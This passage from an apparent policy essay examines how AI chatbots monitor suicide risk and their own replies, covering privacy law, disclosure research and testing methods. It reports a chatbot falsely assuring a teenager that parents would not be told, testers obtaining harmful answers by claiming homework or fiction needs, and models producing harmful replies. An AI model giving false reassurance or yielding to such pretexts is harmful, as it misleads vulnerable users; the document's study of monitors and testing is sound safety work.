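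Suicide calls for a different rule, because the person most at risk from a police visit is the user. In August 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police. The following month it announced that it would contact the authorities if a suicidal user under 18 was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach the parents. Trying the parents first resembles the crisis lines' practice of starting with the least invasive help.

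### Did the alerts and the replies fail together?

CCDH's test is unusually useful because it checked both the replies and the alerts on the same accounts. The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful. They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the other 71 questions, often claiming that they needed the answer for homework or a story, and got another 49 harmful answers. In total, 98 of the 120 tests (82%) ended in a harmful answer. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that CCDH's method isn't applied consistently across AI products.

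The researchers chose hard questions and kept pushing, so these figures don't estimate what ordinary teenagers receive. The American and Canadian accounts, whose parents received no alerts, had 60 tests between them. Even if all 60 produced harmful answers, the other 38 harmful answers must have gone to the British and Irish accounts, whose parents did receive alerts. By the same arithmetic, at least 38 went to the American and Canadian accounts.

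| Accounts | Did the parents get an alert? | Tests ending in a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and Ireland | Yes, both | At least 38 of 60 |
| United States and Canada | No, neither | At least 38 of 60 |

On two accounts, OpenAI's monitoring detected a child in danger while ChatGPT was still giving that child harmful answers. On the other two, both protections failed. Four accounts are too few to show whether the failures coincide more often than chance would predict. All the alerts were about suicide and self-harm. Brinsa reports that the researchers considered half of ChatGPT's first replies to the eating-disorder questions harmful, yet no alert mentioned eating disorders.

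The Youth AI Safety Institute, by contrast, found that ChatGPT generally refused to help its testers hurt themselves and often told them to talk to an adult, but the parents linked to the new accounts received no alerts. The assistant must have detected the danger in many of these conversations to answer as it did, so the missing alerts can't be explained by every part of the system misreading the messages.

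The monitor and the assistant failed in one respect because they were too separate. The institute has a screenshot in which ChatGPT tells a 16-year-old that it won't contact the parents, although parental alerts were on for the account. This is a conduct fault, because it falsely reassures a teenager about something that could decide what they disclose. The answer NPR received about Trusted Contact was a milder error of the same kind. A company can keep the two separate and still give the assistant an accurate description of what the monitor does.

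Danger signals from users also seem to get reviewed much faster than the assistant's conduct. OpenAI aims to review a possible suicide risk within an hour. In 2025, CCDH used a teenager's account to file 20 complaints about harmful replies. Two weeks later, OpenAI had answered one, and that answer didn't address the harmful content, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. OpenAI may have read the complaints it didn't answer, though the person who filed them had no way to tell, and it may find most bad replies in other ways.

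None of this shows whether OpenAI uses one monitor or two. Testers would see many careful replies and very few alerts if a single model scored each conversation for danger, with a low threshold for mentioning a trusted adult and a high one for emailing a parent. They would see the same thing if two unrelated models handled replies and alerts, and the alert model was poor.

A missing alert is just as hard to interpret. The detector may have missed the danger or scored it just under the threshold. A reviewer may have read the conversation and disagreed with the detector, or not reached it in time. The parent's and child's accounts may not have finished linking. Each cause has a different remedy, but the parent sees only that no alert arrived.

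Outsiders can learn a little more about why a Trusted Contact alert failed. According to the feature's help page, ChatGPT always tells the user when a conversation goes to human review. A tester with an adult account could therefore tell two of these explanations apart. If no notice appears, the automated stage didn't flag the conversation. If the notice appears but the contact hears nothing, the problem is in the review or the delivery.

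## Deciding what each monitor may read, keep and disclose

A company has to know whose conversation it is reading to alert a parent or a chosen contact, but it usually doesn't need to know this to learn that its assistant gives bad advice. Even if one model does both jobs, the company can therefore set different rules for each job about what to keep and who may see it.

### What each job needs to know

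| | Helping a user in danger | Checking the assistant's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The account, the age group, and a contact or location if someone has to step in | None |
| Speed | Minutes | Days, except when software blocks a reply before the user sees it |
| Conversations read | All | A random sample, plus replies to users in danger |
| History | Earlier danger signals | Whatever the quality of the reply depends on |
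| Worth keeping | The reason for the alert and the action taken | The reply, the fault and the version of the model |

Software that blocks bad replies has to read every conversation as it happens, but it can discard the text after allowing or blocking each reply and keep only a count.

Age is hard to handle because companies often have to guess it. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* describes a system that estimates age from how people use ChatGPT. The company may also ask for identification in some cases or countries. California's newest chatbot law relies mainly on an age bracket supplied by the user's operating system or app store, which reveals much less.

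Removing names from conversations protects privacy less than it seems to. Someone who describes a custody dispute, a small town and an unusual job is easy to identify without a name. Some health information also has to stay in, because a reviewer can't judge a reply to a suicidal user without knowing that the user was suicidal. But the reviewer seldom needs the rest of the conversation. A note that "the user mentioned suicidal thoughts two messages earlier" is often enough to judge whether advice about sleep was an adequate reply.

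### What a shared record adds

If one database holds both kinds of alert, a single entry can show that the company's product failed a particular user when she was suicidal. It might record that a named woman of 24 wrote on March 3 that she had thought about suicide, that the assistant suggested a walk, and that a reviewer rated the reply inadequate. Separate logs would record her distress and the poor reply, but not that the reply was to her.

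She or her family might need that entry in court. An abusive partner, an insurer or a thief could use it against her. Governments can also ask for it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for users' content in the first half of 2026, 620 for other user data and 28 emergency requests. Those are small numbers for a company with over a billion users, but a company can hand over an entry like hers only if it has kept it.

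The company does sometimes need to link the two. To learn whether bad replies make people worse, it has to connect replies with what users wrote afterwards. A policy reviewer who comes across someone in danger also needs a way to get help to that person.

The records for the two purposes can be kept in separate files. The conduct log could identify each case by a random number, and the clinical team could hold the only list that matches numbers to accounts, deleting each entry after, say, 30 days. Entries have to be kept for longer than policy reviewers take to reach a case. If reviewers take six weeks, a 30-day limit means the entry they need to identify the user will already have been deleted.

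### Samaritans Radar, Facebook and Loris

On October 29, 2014, Samaritans, a British helpline charity, launched an app, Samaritans Radar. People who signed up received an email when someone they followed on Twitter posted a phrase that suggested distress. The people whose tweets it scanned hadn't agreed to this. Critics pointed out that a stalker or bully could sign up and learn when a victim was most vulnerable. Samaritans suspended the app on November 7 and closed it permanently in March 2015.

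The Radar app scanned only public tweets, but it picked out the ones from people's worst moments and sent them to recipients those people hadn't chosen. Trusted Contact avoids this problem by letting the user choose the recipient and leaving out the transcript.

Facebook announced in November 2017 that it would extend its software for detecting suicidal posts and live videos to most of the world, but not the European Union. The software passed posts to reviewers, who could contact emergency services. European privacy law is the usual explanation for the exception. In November 2020, Facebook introduced only the part of the technology that judged content in the EU. It could find self-harm posts and make them less visible or remove them, but not send them to reviewers who might get the author help.

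Crisis Text Line shared data from its conversations, with identifying details removed, with Loris, a customer-service software company it had founded and partly owned. Politico reported on the arrangement on January 28, 2022. Three days later the charity ended it and asked Loris to delete the data. Nobody had shown that any texter had been identified. People objected to the purpose, because texters had written to get through a crisis and Loris was using their words to help train a commercial product.

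### Europe's rules on purpose and health data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to specify why they collect personal data and forbids reusing the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. Compatibility depends partly on how closely the purposes are related, how sensitive the data is, and how the new use could affect the person. Reading conversations to improve an assistant and reading them to find suicidal users are different purposes. One model may serve both, but the company has to tell users about both and have a legal basis for each.

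Article 9 of the GDPR gives health data extra protection by prohibiting its processing unless an exception applies. The most obvious exception is explicit consent. Another covers protecting someone's life, but only if that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, which isn't true of most distressed adults typing to a chatbot. Others cover health care and substantial public interests, under conditions that a general chatbot company may struggle to meet.

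The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 also covers data that reveals sensitive facts indirectly, so it can apply even if a user never mentions a diagnosis. It very probably covers a suicide-risk score attached to an account, as well as a conduct log entry that reads "inadequate reply to a suicidal message", if anyone could trace that entry to the user. Replacing the user's name with a code doesn't prevent tracing while somebody holds the key that links the two.

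Splitting one monitor into two therefore wouldn't exempt the conduct monitor from the rules on health data, though destroying the link to the user might. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including its definition of personal data, so a designer should check the version in force.

### California's two chatbot laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Bots used only for customer service or productivity are exempt. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), trade groups objected that the definition in an earlier draft also covered general-purpose assistants. The enacted wording seems broad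 enough to cover an assistant like ChatGPT.

Under SB 243, a company can't offer such a chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing suicide or self-harm content and for referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. The same protocol therefore has to cover both the chatbot's conduct and the user's danger, but the law doesn't specify how many monitors a company must use.

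From July 1, 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, along with their protocols. The reports can't include personal information, so a simple counter is enough for the referral count. The count will be hard to interpret because it will be high for a chatbot that offers a helpline to everyone who mentions ADHD and low for one that misses most crises.

A newer law, Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine and applies to companies that let under-18s use their companion chatbots. The governor signed it on September 10, 2026, and most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text.

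| | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Users protected | All | Under 18 |
| Response to a crisis | Refer the user to a crisis service | Also, if the threat is credible and imminent, notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a helpline |
| Conversations the company must keep | None specified | Some that indicate self-harm or a risk of it, for at least three years |
| Information for the state | Number of referrals, and protocols | Summaries of outside audits |

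The duty to notify a parent doesn't apply if doing so could put the child at risk of serious harm. This exception would cover a teenager like Amara, the invented 14-year-old whose father was abusive. If the company does notify a parent, it must tell the child.

Once the company has given such a notice, or knows from the conversations that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must preserve the relevant conversations and can't delete the account. A preserved conversation contains both sides, so the law requires something close to a joint record for these children. This requirement is justified because a family can't show what a chatbot wrote if the company has deleted it. But as worded, the law may not require a company to preserve anything if it offers the child a helpline connection, notifies nobody and doesn't learn of serious harm.

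Adam's Law also bars companies from selling children's data and, with few exceptions, lets them use or share it only as needed to provide the service, protect safety and security, comply with the law or defend legal claims. Both monitoring jobs fit within those limits, but using the data to train another company's customer-service software would not.

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's separate clause on minors, which requires break reminders. The deletion probably takes effect in January 2027, six months before the new duties begin. Companies also have to consider other states' laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes a 2025 New York law with similar transparency and safety provisions.

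### OpenAI's safety summaries

A monitor can notice a slow decline only if it has some record of the past. That record could be every conversation, but OpenAI chose to keep notes. In May 2026, it announced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier messages that could matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and are separate from ChatGPT's general memory. ChatGPT uses a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for "a limited time" but doesn't specify how long.

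OpenAI tested its updates on conversations designed to be difficult. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't publish the before-and-after rates for these improvements or for the 65% improvement it reported in 2025. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

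Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average doesn't show how many notes contained errors or how serious they were, so it can't be read as 87% accurate. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, about two-thirds of the notes could have scored 4, perhaps for a minor slip, or one in six could have scored 1, with the rest perfect in either case. A company could accept the first pattern, but the second would be alarming in a file about suicide.

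Suppose a woman asks how to help her suicidal brother, and the note mistakenly records that she is suicidal herself. The next time she asks about medication, ChatGPT might withhold an ordinary answer and offer her a helpline. A monitor that also used the note would need less new evidence to raise an alert, and a reviewer who read the note first might misread her messages in the same way. The opposite error, recording a real disclosure as a line from a short story, is more dangerous because it could make a later warning look harmless.

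The high relevance score makes factual errors more worrying, because the notes concentrate on facts that could change how ChatGPT treats the user. OpenAI's announcement describes no way for users to read or correct the notes. Letting them do so would catch some mistakes, but it would also let someone in danger delete the evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to let the user add a correction and have the company keep both versions until the note expires. Each note should also link to the original message for as long as the company keeps that message, so a reviewer can check the wording before contacting anybody.

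It is also hard to decide how long to keep the notes. Adam Raine used ChatGPT for about seven months, so notes kept for only a week would have left out most of the pattern. But a user who recovered last spring shouldn't be treated as suicidal every time they ask about a bridge. Adam's Law requires companies to turn off a chatbot's long-term memory for children by default, but it doesn't count information needed to keep the child safe as memory, so companies could keep such notes even on children.

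### Do people disclose less when someone may act on it?

The best figures on this come from *Under Reporting of Suicide Ideation in US Army Population Screening*, which describes soldiers who filled in two questionnaires during a routine health reassessment. Of these soldiers, 5.1% reported suicidal thoughts on the anonymous questionnaire, 3.0% on the one linked to their health assessment, and 0.9% in the reassessment itself. More than half of those who reported such thoughts anonymously had told nobody about them.

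If the anonymous answers were true, the official check found fewer than one in five of the soldiers with suicidal thoughts. Better software for reading the official answers could not have found the others, because they had answered no.

In *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality On Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts*, Anestis and Green (2015) gave 789 members of the US National Guard two measures of current suicidal thoughts. The soldiers knew that their answers on one measure could lead to a referral. On that measure, 6.0% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with about 9.5% on the more confidential one (inferred from the published percentages). Of those who reported such thoughts on the more confidential measure, 61.5% denied them on the other.

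Confidentiality doesn't explain all of that inconsistency, since 39.0% of those who reported suicidal thoughts on the measure that could lead to a referral denied them on the confidential one. The two measures also used different questions, and everyone answered them in the same order. Still, the gap is in the expected direction.

Soldiers are probably an extreme case, because they may fear for their careers, but civilians hold back too. *Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional in the past year. In this group, 39% had never told the professional about the thoughts, most commonly because they worried that what they said wouldn't stay confidential. Those who had told the professional rated their relationship with that professional higher on average, so trust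 may matter as well as the formal rules.

Not knowing the rules on disclosure can keep people quiet. A student quoted in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back from a university counsellor because she was studying away from her home state and wasn't sure what its reporting laws required. A patient in *Hopeless but supported in that hopelessness* described a related fear about telling a family doctor: "you can't always control that, or decide who gets to know".

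Many people use chatbots to avoid involving another person. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*. Asked why they turned to AI, 62.4% said they didn't want to burden or worry anyone, and 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant feared that if she went into hospital, nobody could look after her husband, who has Alzheimer's disease. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found similar reasons among 53 people who had used AI during a mental health crisis.

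Varadarajan and her co-authors also had people rank six replies to an explicit statement of suicidal intent. Three replies kept the conversation going, and three offered crisis resources or handed the user over to a human. People without suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked the second three higher by 1.30 places on average. The difference was 0.54 among those with suicidal thoughts and 0.07 among those with at least two signs of high risk. As a group, the people in most danger had no real preference for being handed over, though they weren't against it either. These are survey answers and may not predict what people type in a crisis.

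Suppose, for illustration, that 100 users would disclose suicidal thoughts to an assistant that never reported anyone, and that its replies would help 20 of them. If reporting reduced disclosures as much as linking the questionnaire did for the soldiers, 59 users would disclose, and replies and reports together would have to help 34% of them to match the original 20. If the reduction were as large as in the official health check, only 18 would disclose, so even helping all of them would fall short of 20.

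The reduction for chatbots is probably smaller than that, but a company shouldn't assume it is zero. The company can limit the reduction by reporting rarely, letting people choose who receives a report, and explaining the rules in advance. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people rated honesty about the limits of privacy as slightly more important than detecting a crisis. An assistant that promises confidentiality it can't guarantee may get more disclosures for a while, but a conduct monitor should treat such a promise as a serious fault.

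### Who records the company's own faults?

A company that logs a user's danger signals and acts on them has evidence that it was careful, but a log of the assistant's harmful replies is evidence that its product was defective, and a court may later order the company to hand that log over. Whoever decides which alerts to record, how long to keep them and which totals to publish therefore has a reason to be more thorough about users than about the assistant.

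The published figures fit this pattern. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning, but it hasn't published how often ChatGPT answers them badly in ordinary use. The gap also has an innocent explanation. Experts agree more about danger than about bad replies, so danger is easier to count. Companies also have a strong interest in finding faults before a newspaper or a plaintiff does.

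SB 243 changed in the same direction as it passed through the legislature. The July 2025 version would have required regular outside audits and made companies report how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Under the enacted law, the only figure companies must report is the number of referrals to crisis services, and they don't have to undergo audits.

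Adam's Law brings audits back for chatbots that children can use. An independent auditor must examine each one by 2029 and every two years after that, and must describe the evidence that the company's protections work. The company submits only a summary to the state's Attorney General, though Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, a press release by the law's authors, describes this as submitting the findings. The Attorney General can obtain the full report for cause but must keep it confidential, and the public gets only a high-level summary. Earlier drafts, whose digests CalMatters (2026) reproduces, would have sent the Attorney General every report and required an annual public one. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032, which may exclude many of the smaller companion apps.

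These audits are better than nothing, but an auditor could describe a company's policies at length without reading many replies. Outside reviewers could check more directly by drawing their own random sample of conversations, with names removed, and rating the assistant's replies. They should also sample conversations from users the danger monitor flagged, since a purely random sample would contain very few crises. The company would then publish the rate of inadequate replies next to its figures on users in danger.

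Separate records make it much easier to show outsiders how the assistant behaved. A company can share a conduct log without names at fairly low risk, whereas a joint file would also give outsiders a list of suicidal users. The company could then, with some justification, cite those users' privacy as a reason to refuse.

### The privacy case for combining the jobs

So far, privacy has been a reason to keep the two jobs apart, at least in what they store. But two monitors can also mean two copies of every conversation, two sets of staff with access and perhaps a second supplier, any of which can leak. One system that reads a conversation once, produces two scores and deletes its copy exposes less than two systems that each keep the text for a month.

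The number of people who read conversations probably matters more than the number of models. In the earlier example, checking only the replies to flagged users cut conduct alerts from about 10,000 per million messages to about 66. That would spare thousands of users from having a stranger read their messages, but it would miss faults that have nothing to do with a crisis. Most of the reduction comes from checking fewer replies, so two models in a cascade could achieve it too.

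AI companies are already trying to keep less of their business customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic required businesses using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention. Anthropic has since announced a softer rule that lets some of them keep the data on their own servers.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a different approach, Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's interactions, while the text stays on the customer's servers or is encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert but not the conversation. The customer sees the full alert and can choose to share more. The same system is meant to detect both people who misuse a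 model and AI agents that carry on after being told to stop. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review.

The design would suit a clinic or a university that runs its own chatbot, since the institution could read the alert and help the person. It suits ChatGPT's ordinary users less well because they have no such institution to help them, and a reviewer who saw only "self-harm, severe" couldn't tell a suicidal user from a novelist before contacting a relative. For those users, a company could still have one model read each conversation and write to two separate logs. The clinical team would see the user's name and the messages behind a danger alert. The people who maintain the assistant would see the faulty reply and only as much of the user's story as they need to understand the fault.

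## Testing the arrangement before and after launch

No single test can show a company whether its chosen arrangement works. Tests written in advance cover only the problems their writers thought of, and crises are so rare in real conversations that finding them by reading at random takes enormous effort.

| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Run written test conversations | Whether each monitor catches known problems, and whether both miss the same ones | How often those problems occur in real use |
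| Have software play the user | How the assistant and the monitors cope as a conversation develops | Whether real users would write the same things |
| Read a random sample of unflagged conversations | Problems that nobody anticipated | A precise miss rate, unless the sample is huge |
| Send planted cases through to the final notification | Whether help would arrive, and how soon | How many real users the monitors miss |
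| Track alerts over time | That something has changed | Why it changed |

### Writing the test conversations

The test set should cover all four combinations of a user who is or isn't in danger and an assistant that is or isn't at fault. The harmless conversations need the most care. Questions about appointments are too easy to recognize as harmless, so the set should include messages from crime novelists, students writing about suicide prevention and people who say they are "drowning in work".

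It helps to write each crisis conversation in several versions. Suppose the user writes, "None of this matters, I won't be here in March anyway." In one version the assistant asks what they mean, and in another it wishes them a good spring. The conduct score should differ between the two, but the danger score should hardly change. If it changes much, the assistant's reply is biasing the monitor's judgement of the user. In a third version the user is moving to Leeds in March and the assistant wishes them a good spring, so neither score should trigger an alert. Faults that don't depend on danger, such as an invented medical study, need separate test conversations.

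Indirect signals deserve a large share of the test set. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) tested five language models on 2,046 messages covering six types of crisis and found that all five handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly. The messages are public and would make a useful start, but GPT-4o-mini labelled them. The team chose that model because it agreed best with four experts on 206 other messages. A danger monitor's score against those labels would partly reflect its agreement with GPT-4o-mini rather than its ability to detect danger.

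Single-message tests also can't cover danger that emerges slowly. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, note that chatbots often do well on one explicit crisis message but struggle over many turns. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, built much longer tests from the donated chat histories of 22 people. Software simulated each person over 60 sessions with an assistant that had a memory. In the crisis versions, a crisis occurred halfway through, and the user either never mentioned it again or came back to it, sometimes insisting that they were fine while still showing signs of distress. A control version had no crisis, so a monitor's tester could use it to count false alarms.

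The assistant did something clearly unhelpful in only about 2% of the sessions that Min and colleagues scored. But after a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, it left out support that clinicians expected, such as following up or planning next steps, in 59% of sessions where the user never returned to the subject and 31% of those where they did. A conduct monitor that checks only for harmful statements would pass nearly all of these sessions, so the test set should include replies whose only fault is an omission.

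Clinicians should label each conversation by what a careful reader would conclude from it, not by what later happened to the user. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four in a hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. Most correct alerts would therefore look like false alarms if a company judged them by deaths.

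The company should first measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each job. Then, among the conversations that contain both problems, it should count those that neither monitor flagged. In the earlier example, both monitors would miss about 0.8% of these conversations if their errors were unrelated and 3% if they overlapped completely. A hundred test conversations are too few to distinguish these cases, because the expected counts are about one and three. With 400 conversations, the expected counts are about 3 and 12, which is usually enough of a difference to tell them apart.

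### How VERA-MH checks its simulated users and its judge

Writing hundreds of long conversations by hand is slow. VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, automates the work. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the mental health company Spring Health, describe the current version in *VERA-MH*.

1. A language model plays a user from one of 100 profiles, of which 30 are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none.
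2. It talks to the chatbot for up to 30 turns, and the team recommends two conversations per profile.
3. A second model, the judge, answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, one at a time. Most are yes-or-no questions.
4. The answers determine a rating in each of five areas: whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and respected the limits of an AI.

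In May 2026, Belli and colleagues estimated that testing one company's chatbot cost about $220. At that price, a company could run the test before every update.

Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) found in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* that an early judge gave the same rating as clinicians only 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the area, and tended to be too lenient. The clinicians were also inconsistent with one another. The team then replaced broad ratings with narrow questions and trained the clinicians to use them.

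Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked a later version using 90 simulated conversations, each rated by three clinicians. The clinicians' agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. The judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81 with GPT-4o as the judge, and ranged from 0.77 to 0.82 across the four models the team tried. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together, so outside clinicians might agree less.

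These are good figures for judging replies, but the judge still missed a fair amount of harm. Where most clinicians saw high potential for harm, the four models agreed only 77% to 85% of the time. Compared with individual clinicians, GPT-4o underestimated harm in 4.5% of ratings and overestimated it in 3.9%, so its errors nearly cancelled out. A judge like this can give a fair overall picture of a chatbot while being wrong about many individual conversations, which makes it better suited to comparing two versions of an assistant than to supplying the correct answers for grading a conduct monitor. If it is used to grade a monitor, clinicians should at least read every conversation where the two disagree.

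The simulated users were less convincing. Clinicians found them mostly realistic as people with mental health problems, but only somewhat realistic in how they wrote. The clinicians' rating of the user's risk matched the profile 72% of the time, and when it didn't, they nearly always saw less risk than the profile specified. Their rating of how openly the user disclosed the risk matched only 37% of the time, little better than picking one of the three levels at random. A company that tells a model to play a guarded, evasive user can't assume that it will. Clinicians need to label the finished conversation, or the company may credit the monitor with catching subtle signals that were actually obvious.

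VERA-MH rates the assistant, but a company could run its own monitors on the same conversations. Bentley and colleagues have published their 90 conversations, along with clinicians' ratings of both the user's risk and the chatbot's conduct. A team could use these to compare one joint monitor with two separate ones, a comparison nobody seems to have published. Ninety conversations would reveal only a large difference, but the team would not have to pay for new ratings.

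### Testing suicidal thoughts and plans separately

In VERA-MH's validation study, clinicians faulted a chatbot for missing risk in only 1.5% of ratings, but in 53% they faulted it for not asking whether the user was suicidal or safe. This suggests that an assistant can recognise danger and still respond badly.

Liao and colleagues found a more extreme case of the same thing. They held 960 simulated conversations with six products, including the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. Half involved suicidal thoughts without a plan, and half involved an explicit plan. Grok 4.3 fully recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, but the AI judge found at least five instances of harmful behaviour in 82.5% of all its conversations. A score for the user's danger therefore can't replace a score for the assistant's conduct, even when the assistant itself produces the danger score.

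When the user had a suicide plan, harmful instances also became more common in some products and less common in others. The share of conversations with at least five harmful instances fell from 23% to 10% for GPT-5.5 but rose from 65% to 100% for Grok. Replika's average rose from 6 to 18 harmful instances per conversation. A test set with only explicit plans would make GPT-5.5 look safer than it is with users who are just beginning to think about suicide, and there are presumably more of those users.

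Recognition of the risk fell too, with Character.AI's three characters fully recognising it in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts but only 17% to 28% of those about plans. The scoring rule probably exaggerates this drop, because a conversation can't get the top rating if the character misses even one message about a plan. Liao and colleagues also warn that their judge may react more strongly to explicit content. A company should report results for each stage separately and have clinicians check the judge's ratings at both.

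### How many cases are enough

Suppose a danger monitor catches all n of its test cases. If its true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m is about 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. ASTRA's perfect score on 21 users who showed signs of self-harm is therefore compatible with missing about one such user in seven. Szoke's published interval allows a slightly higher miss rate, 16%, because it uses a stricter convention. The software company October reports a perfect score on 100 cases in *Mental Health Concern Recognition* (2026), a test of whether its AI model recognised possible delusions without reinforcing them. That score still allows a miss rate of about 3%.

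The next table applies the rule to the estimate that 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It assumes that the test cases are as hard as the real ones.

| Cases caught, with no misses | Miss rate could be as high as | People missed each week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 14% | 190,000 |
| 30 | 10% | 135,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 40,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 13,500 |
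| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,350 |

Similar test conversations provide less evidence about a monitor's miss rate than the same number of varied ones. VERA-MH's recommended settings produce 180 conversations with users at some risk, but from only 90 profiles. A perfect score would limit the miss rate to 1.7% if the conversations were independent, or 3.3% if a monitor always succeeded or failed on both conversations from the same profile. Running the same few profiles thousands of times would make the result look much more precise than it is.

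A company can write many test cases, but real ones are harder to collect. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, reviewers would have to read about 60,000 random messages to expect to find 30, which would take 1,000 hours assuming one minute per message. Even if the monitor had caught all 30, it might still miss one in ten such messages overall.

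### Reading conversations that triggered no alert

Reviewers already read the flagged conversations, so a check for misses can concentrate on the unflagged ones. In the example of Cerebral's detector at ChatGPT's base rate, the monitor caught 484 real cases per million messages and missed 16. A random sample of 60,000 unflagged messages would contain about one miss. If reviewers found none, there could still be up to 50 misses per million messages, so they could conclude only that the monitor probably catches at least 91% of real cases.

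The company can find more misses by sampling more heavily from messages that score just below the threshold. Suppose 10,000 of the million messages fall in that group and contain 12 of the 16 misses (both figures are assumed). Reading a random half of the group would turn up about six misses, and doubling that count would give a fair estimate of the group's total. This is far more efficient than sampling evenly, which finds about one miss in every 60,000 messages.

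But the worst misses may have very low scores, because the monitor misinterpreted the conversation completely. The exchange in which a user gave Slingshot's chatbot a private code for self-harm would probably have been one of these. So part of the sample should be purely random, and another part could come from a different AI model that rereads the traffic, as in the audit by Stamatis and colleagues. Reviewers should see enough of each conversation to understand it. Some flagged conversations should be mixed in unlabeled, or reviewers will soon expect to find nothing.

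A random sample of exchanges is much better for measuring the assistant's conduct than for measuring users' danger signals. If 1% of replies contain a certain fault, 5,000 random exchanges will contain about 50 examples, enough for a decent estimate, and probably only two or three users in danger. A company should therefore have reviewers rate both speakers in the random sample, but test the danger monitor mainly on written and planted cases.

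### Sending planted cases all the way through

VERA-MH evaluates only the text of the chatbot's replies, not pop-ups or anything that human staff do outside the conversation, so an arrangement could do well on it without ever delivering an alert. In the outside tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts, many never arrived. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, researchers found that crisis alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios but not in certain higher-risk ones.

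To test the whole chain, the company can set up accounts that name its own staff as the nominated contacts, then send crisis conversations through them. Reviewers should know that such tests exist but not which conversations are tests. To keep the test accounts from standing out, the company should first give them weeks of ordinary use, much like the 30 sessions before the crisis in Min and colleagues' simulations. For cases that would go to the police, the test should stop at the completed referral so that no officers are sent to a fictional address.

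The company should record when the user sent the message, when the monitor flagged it, when a reviewer opened it, what the reviewer decided and when the contact received the notification. These records show at which stage a case was lost. Small losses at each stage add up. If the monitor catches 97% of planted cases, reviewers correctly pass on 90% of those and 98% of the notifications arrive (assumed figures), only 86% of the cases reach the contact. Improving the reviewers' decisions would then help more than improving the monitor.

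The company also has to plant conduct faults by inserting prewritten bad replies into test conversations, because the assistant can't be relied on to misbehave on demand. One useful test combines a bad reply with a danger signal that the danger monitor is known to miss. The conduct monitor should flag the reply, and the policy reviewer who reads it should notice the danger and send the case to the clinicians. If the reviewer only logs the fault and closes the case, the conduct monitor has not served as a backup for the danger monitor.

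If testers planted thirty cases a month and found no failures, they could put an upper limit on the failure rate of 10% after one month and about 1% after ten, provided nothing had changed in the meantime.

### Rechecking after every change

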